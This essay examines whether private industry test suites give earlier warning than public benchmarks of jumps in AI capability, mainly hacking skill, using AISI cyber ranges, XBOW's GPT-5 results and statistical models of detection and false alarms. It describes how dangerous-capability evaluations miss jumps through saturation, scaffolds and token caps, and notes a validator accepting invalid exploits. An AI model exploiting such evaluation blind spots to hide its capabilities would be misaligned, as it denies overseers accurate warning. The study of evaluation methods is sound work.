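# Private industry evaluations as early warnings of jumps in AI capability

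## What private tests, public benchmarks and capability jumps are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many benchmarks are public, meaning anyone can obtain the tasks, run a model on them and post the score on a leaderboard. Companies that build products on AI models, and companies whose business is testing models, also write their own tasks and keep them secret.

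Private tests and public benchmarks can give different results. Suppose a new model scores 96% on a public benchmark of hacking tasks, up from its predecessor's 95%. On a few dozen tasks that a security company has shown to no outsider, it solves twice as many as its predecessor did. A ministry or a bank's security team then has to decide whether a large advance has happened. The private result may be an early sign of one, or the company may have improved its own tools since it tested the previous model, or picked a flattering number for a press release.

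In spring 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking skill. Sceptics answered that GPT-5.5, from its rival OpenAI, did about as well on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and traced the dispute to two causes. Some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and scores on many of the tests were already so close to the maximum that a better model could not score much higher. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap. Two of the most informative, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were public, so secrecy can't be what made them sensitive. A private test may give an early signal because its tasks are secret, hard or new, or because its owner got the model first.

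### Three meanings of "private"

People call a test private when its tasks are secret, when its scores are secret, or when a private business owns it. Tests often meet only some of these conditions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares several tests that meet different combinations of them. OpenAI's in-house hacking exercises, which Epoch AI included in its pool, are another example.

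| Test | Owner | Tasks | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAL | Scale AI, a company | Secret | Public leaderboard |
| Internal cyber ranges | OpenAI, a model developer | In-house | Published with its models |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | NIST, a US government agency | Secret | Public reports |
| HELM | Stanford University | Public | Public |

A private test suite is a collection of tasks whose content its owner keeps secret, whoever the owner is and even if some scores are made public. The definition depends on secrecy because that matters most for early warning. Whether the scores are made public determines who gets the warning, and some never will be. For example, Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Ownership affects how far to trust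 the scores, since a firm with something to sell may gain from a dramatic result.

Truong and colleagues also distinguish between keeping a test's content secret and keeping its design secret. They want the content (the questions, answer keys and scoring procedure) to be secret, but the design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does) to be public. SEAL hides most of both, so readers of its leaderboard can see that a model did well but can tell little about which abilities were tested.

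Private tests can also leak. As Truong and colleagues point out, anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send it the full text of every question, and the developer, which has the most reason to want a good score, can log what arrives. It therefore seems too strong to say that training on tasks nobody ever releases is "impossible by design", as the description of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, does.

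### Who runs private tests

Two kinds of company run the private tests discussed here. Product companies build on other firms' models and test each new one to decide whether to switch to it. Examples are XBOW, which sells automated security testing, and Cursor, which makes a code editor. Developers hire testing firms to find out what a model can do before releasing it. Irregular, a laboratory that according to Axios works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, is a testing firm, as are many red-team firms, whose staff attack a system to find its weak points.

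Whether a company builds products or tests models for developers mostly determines how early it sees a new model. A product company is a customer and gets the model when other customers do. A developer hires a testing firm to inform the release and wants the results in the safety document that accompanies the launch, so the firm needs pre-release access, or permission to test the model before the public can use it. The drawback is that everyone else may have to wait for the developer to publish the results. Epoch AI collected Irregular's scores largely from material that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google published about their own models, which suggests that a testing firm can know results weeks before they become public.

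Some product companies, however, get access to a model before it goes on general sale, which gives them some of a testing firm's head start. Anthropic at first held Mythos Preview back from general sale and offered it through a programme named Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published by IAPS, describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. XBOW also had access to the model.

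### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a gain in what the best models can do that is clearly above the recent trend. A higher score alone doesn't show a jump, because scores go up with almost every release. The idea is older than the current models. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict, and measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In its example, computer chess ratings rose in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress at once.

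Applying that definition requires choosing a trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that AI Impacts' historical studies used the average rate of progress up to each point and treated growth as either linear or exponential. The choice can change the answer considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published realistic numbers that can show how. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months.

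Suppose a model arrives four months after the previous leader and handles tasks four times as long, which is two doublings. At the slower rate, two doublings take 16 months, so the model is 12 months ahead of schedule. At the faster rate, they take 9.4 months, so it is a little over 5 months ahead. The same test result is therefore a huge jump or a moderate one depending on the trend line, which AISI revised within three months.

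Estimates of real jumps are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI found both models well above its trends but could not tell whether the results were a one-off break or the start of faster progress. Jumps are also specific to particular skills. Epoch AI found a clear jump in writing exploits, the code that turns a known software flaw into a working attack, but was unsure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding the flaws.

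A large rise in a benchmark score can be misleading. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. The best models' scores on its public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some graders required details that the instructions left out, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair would pass. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must come from broken ones. The models had surely improved, but the 57-point rise doesn't show by how much. OpenAI withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

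### Hacking tests, and what affects a score

Much of the evidence about jumps comes from two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a deliberately flawed system, such as a website with a weak login page, and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 such tasks from four competitions. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps from first foothold to full control.

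AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. With the models' cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This is in a sense a very clear signal of a jump, but going from no solves to solving every run leaves no earlier trend on that range to measure the jump against. AI Impacts sets such cases aside for the same reason, because any first step up from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress. Zero Energy shows that a large gain happened somewhere between two models, but other tests are needed to measure its size.

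A model takes these tests inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Their scaffold, OpenClaw, let the model type commands, use a web browser and keep working for days.

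Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs first and let people step in at obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as the puzzles websites use to block bots. AISI deliberately limited elicitation in its time-horizon tests. It used a simple scaffold and capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million in its range tests. Because of the cap, the results understate what the models can do, but they remain comparable from one year to the next.

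David Slater, co-founder of the red-team company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. If a company does similar work between testing one model and testing the next, its private test scores will jump, and part of the jump will come from that work rather than from the new model.

Tests can stop being useful in two ways. The first is saturation, when leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's time-horizon suite on every attempt, so a model twice as good would get the same score on those tasks. A test can saturate below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty, because models then can't get the last few points or can get them only by luck. Slater said that by the end of 2025 his company considered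 the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated".

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a short snippet from the description of one programming task, wrote out the fix that programmers had made years before. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce such details for some tasks. The top score on the benchmark had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the answers. Contamination can therefore make capability appear to jump when it has not, whereas saturation hides real jumps. Keeping tasks secret helps against contamination, but the owner must also keep writing harder tasks to avoid saturation.

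### What some weeks of warning are good for

The value of an early signal depends on what other signals would have arrived, and when. Lead time is the time between a decision-maker receiving one signal of a jump and receiving the next-best one. If a ministry hears of a private result on the 1st of the month and public benchmarks show the same jump on the 22nd, the lead time is three weeks.

A developer with early warning can brief governments and give defenders the model first. Anthropic did both with Mythos. Axios reported on March 29 in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the company was privately warning top officials before release, and the Glasswing companies got access on April 7. A government can pass the warning on to businesses. The April 15 *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, by the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026), cited AISI's test of Mythos. It asked company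 boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get certified in basic security and join a free government alert service. The ministers said they would recommend the same measures against ordinary attacks.

Defenders mostly need to work faster. Epoch AI expects wide access to models like Mythos to force organisations to repair flaws much more quickly. A few weeks is enough to clear a backlog of known flaws, but not to replace an ageing system. In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, New Zealand's NCSC suggests that senior leaders ask whether they need to manage vulnerabilities differently if AI finds many more of them. Defenders can also use the models to harden systems, investigate threats and automate responses, as AISI proposes in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

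Early warnings can also concern capabilities other than hacking. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app-building agent four weeks before they published, because cheap agents could soon flood the App Store with submissions. If they had been wrong, Apple would have prepared for a flood that never came. That would have been a false alarm, which is a signal of a jump when none has happened. False alarms also make people less attentive to the next warning.

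## In theory, when does a private test give the earlier warning?

A private test may show a capability jump first for several reasons, of which secrecy is probably not the most important. Separating these reasons helps show how much lead time secrecy adds.

### Five sources of lead time

| Source | Why the signal comes sooner | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier access | Testing starts before the model is on sale | An agreement with the developer |
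| Task difficulty | A gain in ability moves the score a lot | Tasks at the right level |
| Scaffold and budget | The tester gets more out of the model | Engineering work and money |
| Less contamination | The model can't have memorised the answers | Secret or very new tasks |
| Faster reporting | The result soon reaches someone who can act | A contact, and permission to talk |

Suppose a testing firm gets a model on March 1 and tells a ministry about a jump on March 10. The model goes on sale on March 22. The established public benchmarks are too saturated to show the jump, but a new, harder one shows it on April 20. The private test therefore has a lead of 41 days. If the firm had got the model on March 22 like everyone else, it would have reported on March 31, so early access accounts for 21 of the 41 days. The other 20 come from having suitable tasks ready, and none come from keeping those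 tasks secret. If the firm's contract had forbidden it to report before launch, the ministry would have heard on March 22, and the lead would have shrunk by 12 days.

Early access can't add more time than the developer allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off in how long that access lasts. In a short window, outside evaluators have too little time to design good tests and properly elicit the model's capabilities. In a longer one, such as 20 business days before release, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says in its guide *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated benchmarks take days and that closer study of a worrying capability takes from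 a few days to a couple of weeks. A firm with a month's access could therefore usually finish before launch.

A tester with a better scaffold or a bigger budget gets an earlier warning because it sees results that others will get only later. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with a typical published budget of 64,000. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget understates each generation by more than the last. A company that pays for long attempts may notice a jump that doesn't show up on a leaderboard with a small token budget. But anyone willing to pay for the tokens can run equally long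 attempts on a public benchmark.

Secrecy helps prevent contamination, but a new public benchmark is no more contaminated than a private one. If its creators publish it after a developer has finished collecting a model's training data, the model can't have learned the answers from it. Secret tasks gain their advantage over the following months, as developers train new models on data that may include the public tasks.

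Secrecy can also slow reporting. Outsiders can't rerun a secret test, so a ministry that wants confirmation has to arrange its own tests. Developers may also give early access only to firms that promise not to talk about what they find. That promise concerns the results, though, so a firm that uses public tasks could make it too.

Open results can arrive late too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers don't give a test date, so the study had to estimate it. In the 746 usable papers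 that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. By either measure, the models were already behind when they were tested, and publication added further delay, so a reader who relied on these papers would learn of a jump very late. Public leaderboards can be much faster.

### How difficulty affects the signal

A simple model from test theory shows how much task difficulty matters. In the Rasch model, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies to language models, the probability p of solving a task depends only on the gap between the AI model's ability a and the task's difficulty d:

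p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

This is a logistic curve. When ability equals difficulty, the AI model solves the task half the time. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same curve for the scores of whole benchmarks.

If a new model's ability is one unit above its predecessor's, the rise in its score on a test of 100 equally difficult tasks depends on how hard those tasks are. If the tasks lie three units below the old model's ability, the score rises from 95.3% to 98.2%. If they match the old model's ability, it rises from 50% to 73.1%. Some of any rise could be luck, so the useful number is the rise divided by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone produces. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p₁(1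 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n. It is 2.5 percentage points for the nearly saturated test and 6.7 for the well-matched one.

| Test of 100 tasks | Old model | New model | Gain in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly saturated | 95.3% | 98.2% | 1.2 |
| Well matched | 50.0% | 73.1% | 3.5 |
| Hard | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.2 |
| Very hard | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |

If the two models were equally capable, luck would produce a gain of 1.2 standard errors about one time in eight, and a gain of 3.5 less than one time in 3,000. An improvement that is nearly impossible to overlook on the well-matched test is therefore easy to overlook on the nearly saturated one. To make the nearly saturated test as informative, its owner would need about 870 tasks instead of 100.

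Tests that are too hard fail in the same way. On the very hard test, there is a 40% chance that neither model solves a single task. Such a test does detect enormous gains. If ability rose by six units, the score would go from 0.2% to 50%. AISI's Zero Energy range, where results went from no solves to all, looks like such a case. But smaller jumps along the way don't show up in the score.

Real tests are noisier than this. A model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together, so 100 tasks usually provide less information than 100 independent ones. With 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, the well-matched gain is only 2.2 standard errors, so a company that tests on a few dozen tasks should be careful about announcing a jump.

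The calculation doesn't depend on who can read the tasks. A fresh public benchmark at the right difficulty gives the same 3.5 standard errors as a private test suite. Such tasks can also be produced on demand. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* describes a search procedure that takes plain requests and adds complications until the model passes about half the time, using only the access that any paying customer has.

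There is some direct evidence that secrecy doesn't keep a test useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and called one saturated when the scores of its top five models differed little compared with the expected noise. By that measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with secret test data were no less saturated than those with public data, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could have missed quite a large effect. Older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks tended to be more saturated, and these findings rest on more data. Even so, about 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated.

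### Spreading tests over unknown levels of ability

A tester rarely knows how capable the next model will be, so it has to decide how to spread its tasks over easy and hard levels. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this decision. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and has four main parts:

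- The true level of danger, which rises over time and which nobody observes directly.
- The estimated level, which is the highest level at which any test has found the capability.
- The test sensitivity at each level, meaning how good the available tests are at detecting danger of that degree.
- A threshold, which is the level at which a decision-maker wants a warning.

A test for a level above the true one always comes back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. After the true level passes the threshold, the chance that no test has detected this is e^(−S), where S is the test sensitivity summed over the levels between the threshold and the true level. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per level, a system two levels past the threshold goes undetected with probability e^(−1), or 37%. With a sensitivity of 2 per level, the probability is under 2%.

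Bova and colleagues worked through several cases with the threshold at level 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. The strong suite in the table is four times as sensitive as the weak one. "Thin above level 6" means sensitivity drops to 0.1 per level from there on.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay when noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong at all levels | Close to 0 | 0.5 steps |
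| Weak at all levels | Just under 0.1 | 1.5 steps |
| Strong, but thin above level 6 | About 0.1 | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak, but thin above level 6 | 0.4 | 1.27 steps |

The last row shows a shorter average delay than the second, even though its tests are worse, because the average counts only crossings that the tests eventually catch. When testing is sparse at high levels, crossings that would have been caught late are missed instead. An average lead time or delay can therefore mislead unless the share of missed events is reported with it. If the threshold lies above the level where testing becomes sparse, both suites have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing.

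Even when testing is equally good at every level, the estimate lags behind the true capability. The gap settles at about 1 divided by the sensitivity, which is two levels when the sensitivity is 0.5. It grows quickly once capability moves into a range with few tests.

The same formula applies to a sudden jump. Suppose a new model goes straight from level 4 to level 8, and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. The tests then have a 78% chance of detecting that it has passed level 5. If there are fewer tests above level 6, the chance falls to 50%. The chance of detecting such a jump therefore depends on whether someone wrote tests for levels 7 and 8 before any model could pass them.

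Bova and colleagues conclude that testers should split a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for much higher levels. A tester that covers only the nearby levels falls further behind, because each low estimate leads it to aim the next tests too low. A tester that covers only a distant threshold can't see models approaching it, and may cut its funding because nothing seems to be happening. They also recommend starting early, since a late start requires more money in less time and leaves less data on how fast danger is rising. They warn that competition between developers reduces the time and money available for tests. In their simulation of this competition, early funding keeps estimates accurate for a while, but the estimates become badly wrong just past the threshold.

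This advice probably suits product companies poorly, because they have much more reason to write tasks that today's models can almost do than tasks that no model will solve for two years.

The numbers in these cases are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues have not fitted the model to real tests. They point out that one can rarely tell how sensitive a real evaluation is. The model also assumes that tests never report a danger that isn't there. Real tests sometimes do, so the model can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a more sensitive suite would produce.

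### Signals from inside training

A developer can look for a jump before the model is finished by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various stages of training. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already run light tests during training and look for breaks from the usual pattern of improvement between generations. It adds that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world capabilities from such improvements.

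Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to do better by looking inside the model for a precursor, an internal change that comes before the capability. The capability was induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, the model predicts "B" after the next "A". Earlier research had found that one component, which attends to the previous token, forms before induction does.

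Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. Each acquired induction abruptly, between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that went off when the precursor reached a fixed strength came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. It also predicted which models would acquire induction sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). A rule based on the training loss, the model's average prediction error, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change while it was happening.

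To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm stayed off in all 15. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to two new set-ups, where 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 models acquired induction within the predicted interval.

Two further experiments broke the rule. In one, Howe designed a language in which looking at the preceding token is useful for reasons other than induction. The precursor then formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, giving ten false alarms. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well as the precursor removed all ten. In the other experiment, halving either the learning rate or the batch size (two basic training settings) made the gap between precursor and capability about 2.3 times as long, so a fixed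 lead of 975 steps no longer held. But the alarm still came at a consistent proportion of the time the capability took to appear, about 84% across 80 runs. A forecast based on this ratio was right for all five models in a further blind test.

It is a careful study of a very easy case. The models had two layers, Howe trained them on a single graphics card, and the precursor was already known. Nobody knows of a comparable precursor for writing exploits. A frontier developer also has one training run to study instead of 30, and no matching runs in which the capability can't appear. The corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

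If the method ever works on large models, it would give more lead time than any test of a finished model. It would also be more private than a secret test suite, because normally only the developer has the checkpoints. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains are still lacking, and that the leading developers hold much of the most informative data, at least on the automation of AI research. Security companies and public leaderboards have about equally little access to that data.

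### Scoring a warning system

To judge any of these signals, someone has to define beforehand what counts as an alarm, such as "a score at least six months ahead of the trend over the previous year". Otherwise, a company can look back after a jump and find some number that rose early enough to look like a warning.

In an analysis by Ho and colleagues, the exact threshold decided the result. They put many public benchmarks on a common scale and looked for points where the pace of progress at least doubled. In the historical data, the best-fitting break came in April 2024, when the pace rose by a factor of 1.95. This did not count as an alarm under their rule, but it would have with a threshold of 1.9.

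With the rule fixed, each model release falls into one of four groups. Suppose a test suite has covered 20 releases, four of which were jumps:

| | Jump | No jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 3 hits | 4 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 12 correct silences |

The probability of detection is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that were wrong, is 4 out of 7, or 57%. The false alarm rate, the share of ordinary releases that set off an alarm, is 4 out of 16, or 25%. A minister who has just received a warning needs the ratio. When jumps are rare, the rate is much lower than the ratio, so a company could advertise the rate instead.

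Meteorologists have long scored tornado warnings this way. The number of correct silences in their table is unknown, because it isn't clear how to count the occasions when there was neither a warning nor a tornado (Glahn, 2005). AI releases are easier to count, provided the tester records every model it ran, including those that showed no jump in capability.

Lead time belongs next to the table, since a correct warning is worthless once everyone knows. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* reports the fraction of tornadoes with an advance warning separately from the average lead time for those tornadoes. This avoids a problem in the results of Bova and colleagues, where worse tests had a shorter average delay. A system can also do well on one measure and badly on the others, since warning less often is an easy way to reduce false alarms. According to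 the Department of Commerce's inspector general, the US National Weather Service met its goal for the false alarm ratio in 9 of 12 years but consistently fell short on detection and lead time.

In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method, which uses public data, detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate. A private test suite would be a real improvement if it gave its alarm within a month and was wrong less often. Several firms monitoring at once would together produce more false alarms than any one of them alone.

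### A fair backtest

A backtest would apply this scoring to past releases to show which tests would have given the earlier warning. The comparison is fair only if the private and public tests are as similar as possible apart from secrecy.

The list of jumps has to come from a source independent of both the public benchmarks and the private suite. If the public benchmarks define what counts as a jump, the private suite can never be credited with detecting one they missed, and its extra alarms all count as false. A better reference would be later, harder tests from neither set, run on all the old models. The trend line also has to use only the data available on each date, since later results can shift it, as AISI's did.

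All models need to be tested with the same scaffold and the same budgets. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds on five models, points out that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. If a company improved its scaffold between two models, it has to rerun the older model with the new scaffold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that, when thresholds are based on the rate of progress, better scaffolds may also improve older models' performance, in which case the baseline trend needs to be re-examined. For budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over a wide range of token budgets, giving each generation the same budget at each point. A fixed small budget would hide part of the newer model's gain.

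The tests should also match in age, number of tasks and starting score. If models score 50% on a new private suite and 95% on a five-year-old public benchmark, comparing the two would show only that difficulty matters. Each result needs three dates: when the tester got the model, when the tester had the score, and when somebody able to act heard about it. With these, the backtest can report the actual lead time and what it would have been if everyone had got the model on the same day. The difference is the part due to early access.

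The best way to isolate the effect of secrecy is to run a new experiment rather than compare past results. A tester could write one set of tasks, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. Both halves would have the same age and average difficulty, and the tester could run both on every new model. At first the scores should agree, apart from chance. If scores on the public half later rise above those on the secret half, the likely reason is that models have trained on the public tasks. The time this takes shows how long a new public benchmark stays as trustworthy as a private one. The tester would also need to keep the secret tasks out of developers' logs.

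Testers should write all of this down before running anything. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers do this, but that it can be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a test only during the run. Keeping a dated record of every change would mostly solve that problem.

A small sample is harder to deal with. Clear jumps are rare, and most private test suites are new. With only five jumps on record, if a private suite detected four and a public benchmark detected three, that would be too small a difference to show which is better. For the next few years, a backtest could identify a very bad warning system but could hardly distinguish between two good ones.

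## Security companies' own test suites

In August 2025, three organisations reported how OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, had done in their own hacking tests. OpenAI found almost no gain over its previous model. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, reported the largest jump it had ever measured. Irregular, a testing firm, reported a result between the two.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model on August 7, compares GPT-5's reasoning version with its predecessor, o3. On capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 did about as well as o3, or slightly worse. Like o3, it could not finish any of OpenAI's cyber ranges unaided, even the easy ones. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its threshold for high cyber risk.

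*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), a post that XBOW published eight days later, reported a very different experience. XBOW's agent carries out penetration tests, in which it tries to break into a customer's systems with permission and reports the flaws it can prove. Until then, the agent had worked best with an "alloy" of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. XBOW replaced them with GPT-5 and left the rest of the agent unchanged.

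| XBOW's measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate on the internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other engine's finds made in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in file-read tests | 18% | None |
| Live targets broken into in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |

The second row compares the vulnerabilities the two engines found. In one run, GPT-5 found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the old engine found, while the old engine found 23% of those that GPT-5 found. If both percentages describe the same pair of runs, GPT-5 found about three times as many vulnerabilities as the old engine.

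The live targets were real companies' websites on HackerOne, a platform through which firms invite hackers to look for flaws. XBOW had demonstrated its agent on them at the Black Hat security conference, and it repeated the run a week later with GPT-5.

In file-read tests, GPT-5 produced no false positives and almost twice as many findings as before. In another category, XBOW's validator, software that checks whether a claimed exploit works, sometimes accepted invalid exploits from GPT-5. Automated scoring in general has this problem, because a more inventive model can make mistakes that nobody built the checker to catch, which raises its score.

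OpenAI had also asked Irregular to run its own test suite on GPT-5, and included the results in the system card. Irregular saw meaningful improvements in how the model planned and carried out multi-step actions. But the model sometimes identified the right path and then didn't take it, because it rated the path as unlikely to work or pursued a simpler idea that failed. Irregular judged it smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable offensive tool.

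### Why the three tests disagreed

The case shows that companies' own tests can give contradictory results for the same model in the same month. It can't show that private tests are better than public ones, because all three organisations ran their own tests instead of a shared public benchmark.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 55% to 79% unless XBOW's benchmark was very small. The rise would be 2.4 standard errors with 40 tasks and 3.7 with 100.

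OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with its alloy. These different baselines probably don't explain the disagreement, because o3 would have to be much better than the alloy, and XBOW had got little out of o3 when it tried the model in its agent. GPT-5's lead over o3 in that agent was therefore probably even bigger than its lead over the alloy.

De Moor and Ziegler emphasise XBOW's scaffold, which includes tools designed for language models, teams of specialised agents and a coordinator that directs them. OpenAI's system card described its own results as likely lower bounds because better scaffolding could raise them. XBOW's scaffold can't have produced the 24-point gain by itself, since the alloy used the same scaffold, but it may have brought out strengths in GPT-5 that OpenAI's set-up didn't. It would probably also have helped with the weakness that Irregular saw, because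 a coordinator can send an agent back to a lead it has dropped.

How XBOW counted steps may also have affected GPT-5's results. GPT-5 wrote long sequences of commands that combined exploring a target with the next stage of the attack in one step. If a test allows a fixed number of steps, a model that does more per step has an advantage. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the opposite case, which XBOW encountered in April 2026. Within a fixed number of steps, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than earlier models because it took smaller steps. When XBOW counted tokens instead, Opus 4.7 got further than its predecessor. If XBOW's 2025 benchmark limited the number of steps, then part of GPT-5's gain, and of the fall from 24 steps to 17, came from taking bigger ones. Bigger steps can't explain the whole gain, though, because GPT-5 still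 broke into nearly twice as many targets in live runs that gave both engines equal time.

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. The alloy scored 55% on XBOW's benchmark, close to the level where a gain in ability raises the score most. In the Rasch model, a rise from 55% to 79% requires a gain of about 1.1 units. On tasks that a model solves 1% of the time, the same gain raises the score to only 3%, so it could easily have failed to show up on OpenAI's cyber ranges. Difficulty explains the capture-the-flag result less well. If o3 solved about a quarter of those tasks, a general gain of 1.1 units should have raised the score to about half, but OpenAI saw a slight fall.

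The remaining difference is the mix of tasks. XBOW's agent attacks web applications, while capture-the-flag collections usually also include cryptography and other puzzles. De Moor and Ziegler conclude that GPT-5 must have much greater general security expertise, which OpenAI's tests failed to bring out. The evidence seems to fit a narrower claim better: that GPT-5 had become much better at exploring a live website with tools and writing long, working scripts.

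By November 2025 OpenAI's capture-the-flag score had reportedly climbed from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model specialised for programming. Because the later model had further training, its score is weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do in August, and the rise doesn't show that OpenAI's tests had caught up with XBOW's. If the tasks and scaffold stayed the same, the rise even counts slightly against XBOW's broader claim, because it would mean that OpenAI's tests could detect a large gain in hacking skill and had not detected one for GPT-5.

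Still, for anyone responsible for securing websites, XBOW's result was a useful signal, and it came eight days after the model went on sale.

### XBOW's results in 2026

By spring 2026, XBOW was getting models before their release. It published its findings on Opus 4.7 the day Anthropic released the model, and its findings on GPT-5.5 a week later, after a couple of weeks of early access.

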